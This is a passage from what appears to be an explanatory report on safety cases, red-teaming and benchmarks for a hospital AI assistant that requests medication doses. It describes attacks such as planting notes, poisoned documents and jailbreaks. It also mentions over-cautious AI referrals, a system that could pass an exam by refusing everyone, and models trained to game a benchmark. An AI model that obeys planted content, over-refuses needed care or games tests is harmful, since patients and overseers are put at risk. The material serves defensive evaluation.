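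| Red teams have attacked the whole deployed system | Reports on the teams' skill, time, access and results | An effect that isn't on the list, or tests of the model alone |
| Staff notice and report incidents | Logs, a named person who reads them, and trial incidents | Trial incidents that nobody reports |
| Any change of model or scope reopens approval | A fixed model version, and software that suspends the assistant when the version or its permissions change | A silent update, or a new drug or group of patients without a review |

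The first claim concerns the worst permitted act, so the reviewers assume that the attacker always succeeds. They might find that a confused patient can't press the call button, so nobody would notice if the assistant stopped requesting her doses. The hospital could exclude such patients or have nurses visit them at fixed times. The reviewers might also find that some patients take a cold remedy from home that contains paracetamol. The cabinet doesn't count those doses, so the doctor has to ask about them before writing the order. The reviewers should also consider all 30 patients missing their doses on one night, because a single attack could cause that and two nurses might struggle to respond.

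The second claim is the easiest to test. Testers take the model's place and request the wrong drug, a double dose, a dose two hours early or a dose from another patient's order. They also send two requests at the same moment and change the clock. Software can detect whether the cabinet opened, so nobody has to judge the answers. At one request a second, 30,000 different requests take a little over eight hours. Attackers can choose their requests here too, so the hospital shouldn't rely on the number of requests tested alone. But the cabinet has only a few short rules, so an engineer can read them all, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

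For the third claim, the red team needs the real notes system, the real settings and a cabinet filled with dummy packs. It should be able to plant notes and mislead staff as well as talk to the model. The team defeats the case if it causes something nobody had listed, for example by getting a nurse to enter a new order based on something the assistant wrote in a log. Steering the model does not by itself defeat the case, because the first two claims already allow for it. A test of a different product, like Mindgard's test of Doctronic's public chatbot, would not be enough to support the claim.

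The hospital can test the fourth claim by secretly arranging 20 harmless incidents, such as dummy orders that the assistant ignores. If staff report all 20, they might still miss up to 14 per cent of similar incidents. That miss rate may be acceptable if each incident causes a few hours of pain, but not if one could cause a death. The hospital also has to give outsiders a way to report problems.

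The fifth claim determines how long the rest of the evidence remains valid. If the vendor supplies a new model with the same permissions, the evidence for the first two claims is still valid because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The red team has to test again, since the new model may write different things in the log. If the hospital lets the assistant request morphine, the hospital has to start again from the first claim.

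Approval should also be reopened if an organisation makes its system refer fewer cases to a physician, because this removes part of a safeguard even if the model and the list of drugs stay the same. In Utah, doctors judged some of the AI's referrals to be overly cautious. According to TechTarget, the state's AI office responded that caution was welcome in a new system and that it was in no hurry to reduce it, but that doing so in the long term would improve access to care.

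### Safety cases for AI and their critics

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, describes four similar kinds of argument for the most capable AI models. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The case for the ward assistant relies mainly on outside controls. A case for open-ended diagnosis would have to rely much more on trustworthiness, which is the hardest property to establish for a model that people can manipulate.

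Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents at MIT, objects to safety cases because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. For example, after a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and 14 people died, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. It blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A column of possible defeaters helps against this bias only if someone with no stake in approval fills it in and tries to make the defeaters happen.

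### Benchmarks as evidence

A benchmark can give a regulator or buyer a common test to ask for. Goel and colleagues propose a measure they call the *Resilience Gap*:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers in ordinary tests − share of safe answers under attack

Before release, an organisation would set the largest acceptable gap for each type of hazard. It would test again after a model update or when a new class of attack appears, and keep the prompts, answers and settings so that auditors could check the results. This would supply some of the evidence for the third and fifth claims about the ward assistant.

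The gap can mislead a buyer who looks at it alone. A model that gives safe answers 50 per cent of the time normally and 48 per cent under attack has a gap of 2 points. One that falls from 95 to 85 per cent has a gap of 10 but is much safer in both conditions. The draft benchmark also takes its prompts from a set that developers can practise on, and uses jailbreaks that are already public. A company could therefore train its model to do well on the benchmark without making the model much harder for an adaptive attacker to manipulate. Goel and colleagues describe results from the underlying safety benchmark as indicators, "not guarantees".

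MPIB is closer to a hospital's needs because it grades clinical harm, but Lee, Jang and Choi also limit what they claim for it. Their indirect tests assume a poisoned document has already reached the model, so a hospital still has to estimate how often an attacker could get one there. If that happened in one consultation in 10,000, and the model then gave a seriously harmful answer 37.5 per cent of the time, about one consultation in 27,000 would be affected. Every type of attack in the test set also appears in the training set, so the benchmark doesn't measure resistance to new types.

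The ranking of models can also depend on the judge. When Lee, Jang and Choi replaced their main judge with Llama-3.1-70B, the ranking of the 13 models by serious harm from poisoned documents stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order). With Qwen-2.5-32B as the judge, the correlation was only 0.46. Two hospitals that used the same benchmark with different judges could reasonably buy different models.

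### Licensing AI clinicians

In a TechTarget article, Eric Bressman, who wants common standards for AI clinicians, argues that standards for doctors arose "to protect patients from uneven training and unproven practitioners". A licence would have clear advantages over separate agreements like Utah's, because every company would face the same test and a regulator could suspend a system everywhere once an attack on it became public.

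A medical licence can last for years because a doctor's competence seldom changes overnight, but a vendor can replace a model in an afternoon, so the analogy with doctors is weak in this respect. Michelle Mello's worry about scope creep also applies here, since someone needs to stay in firm control as a system's role expands. A workable licence would cover one version of a model with stated permissions, and would lapse if the version or the permissions changed.

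The contents of the exam matter just as much. The 95 per cent agreement that Utah requires in its later pilots doesn't measure resistance to manipulation. Medical exams don't either, since many of the licensed doctors in Kravitz and colleagues' study prescribed a drug because an actor asked for it. An exam for AI would have to include altered records and test patients who insist, plead and lie. It would also have to include some patients who press hard for a treatment they need, so that a system couldn't pass by refusing everyone.
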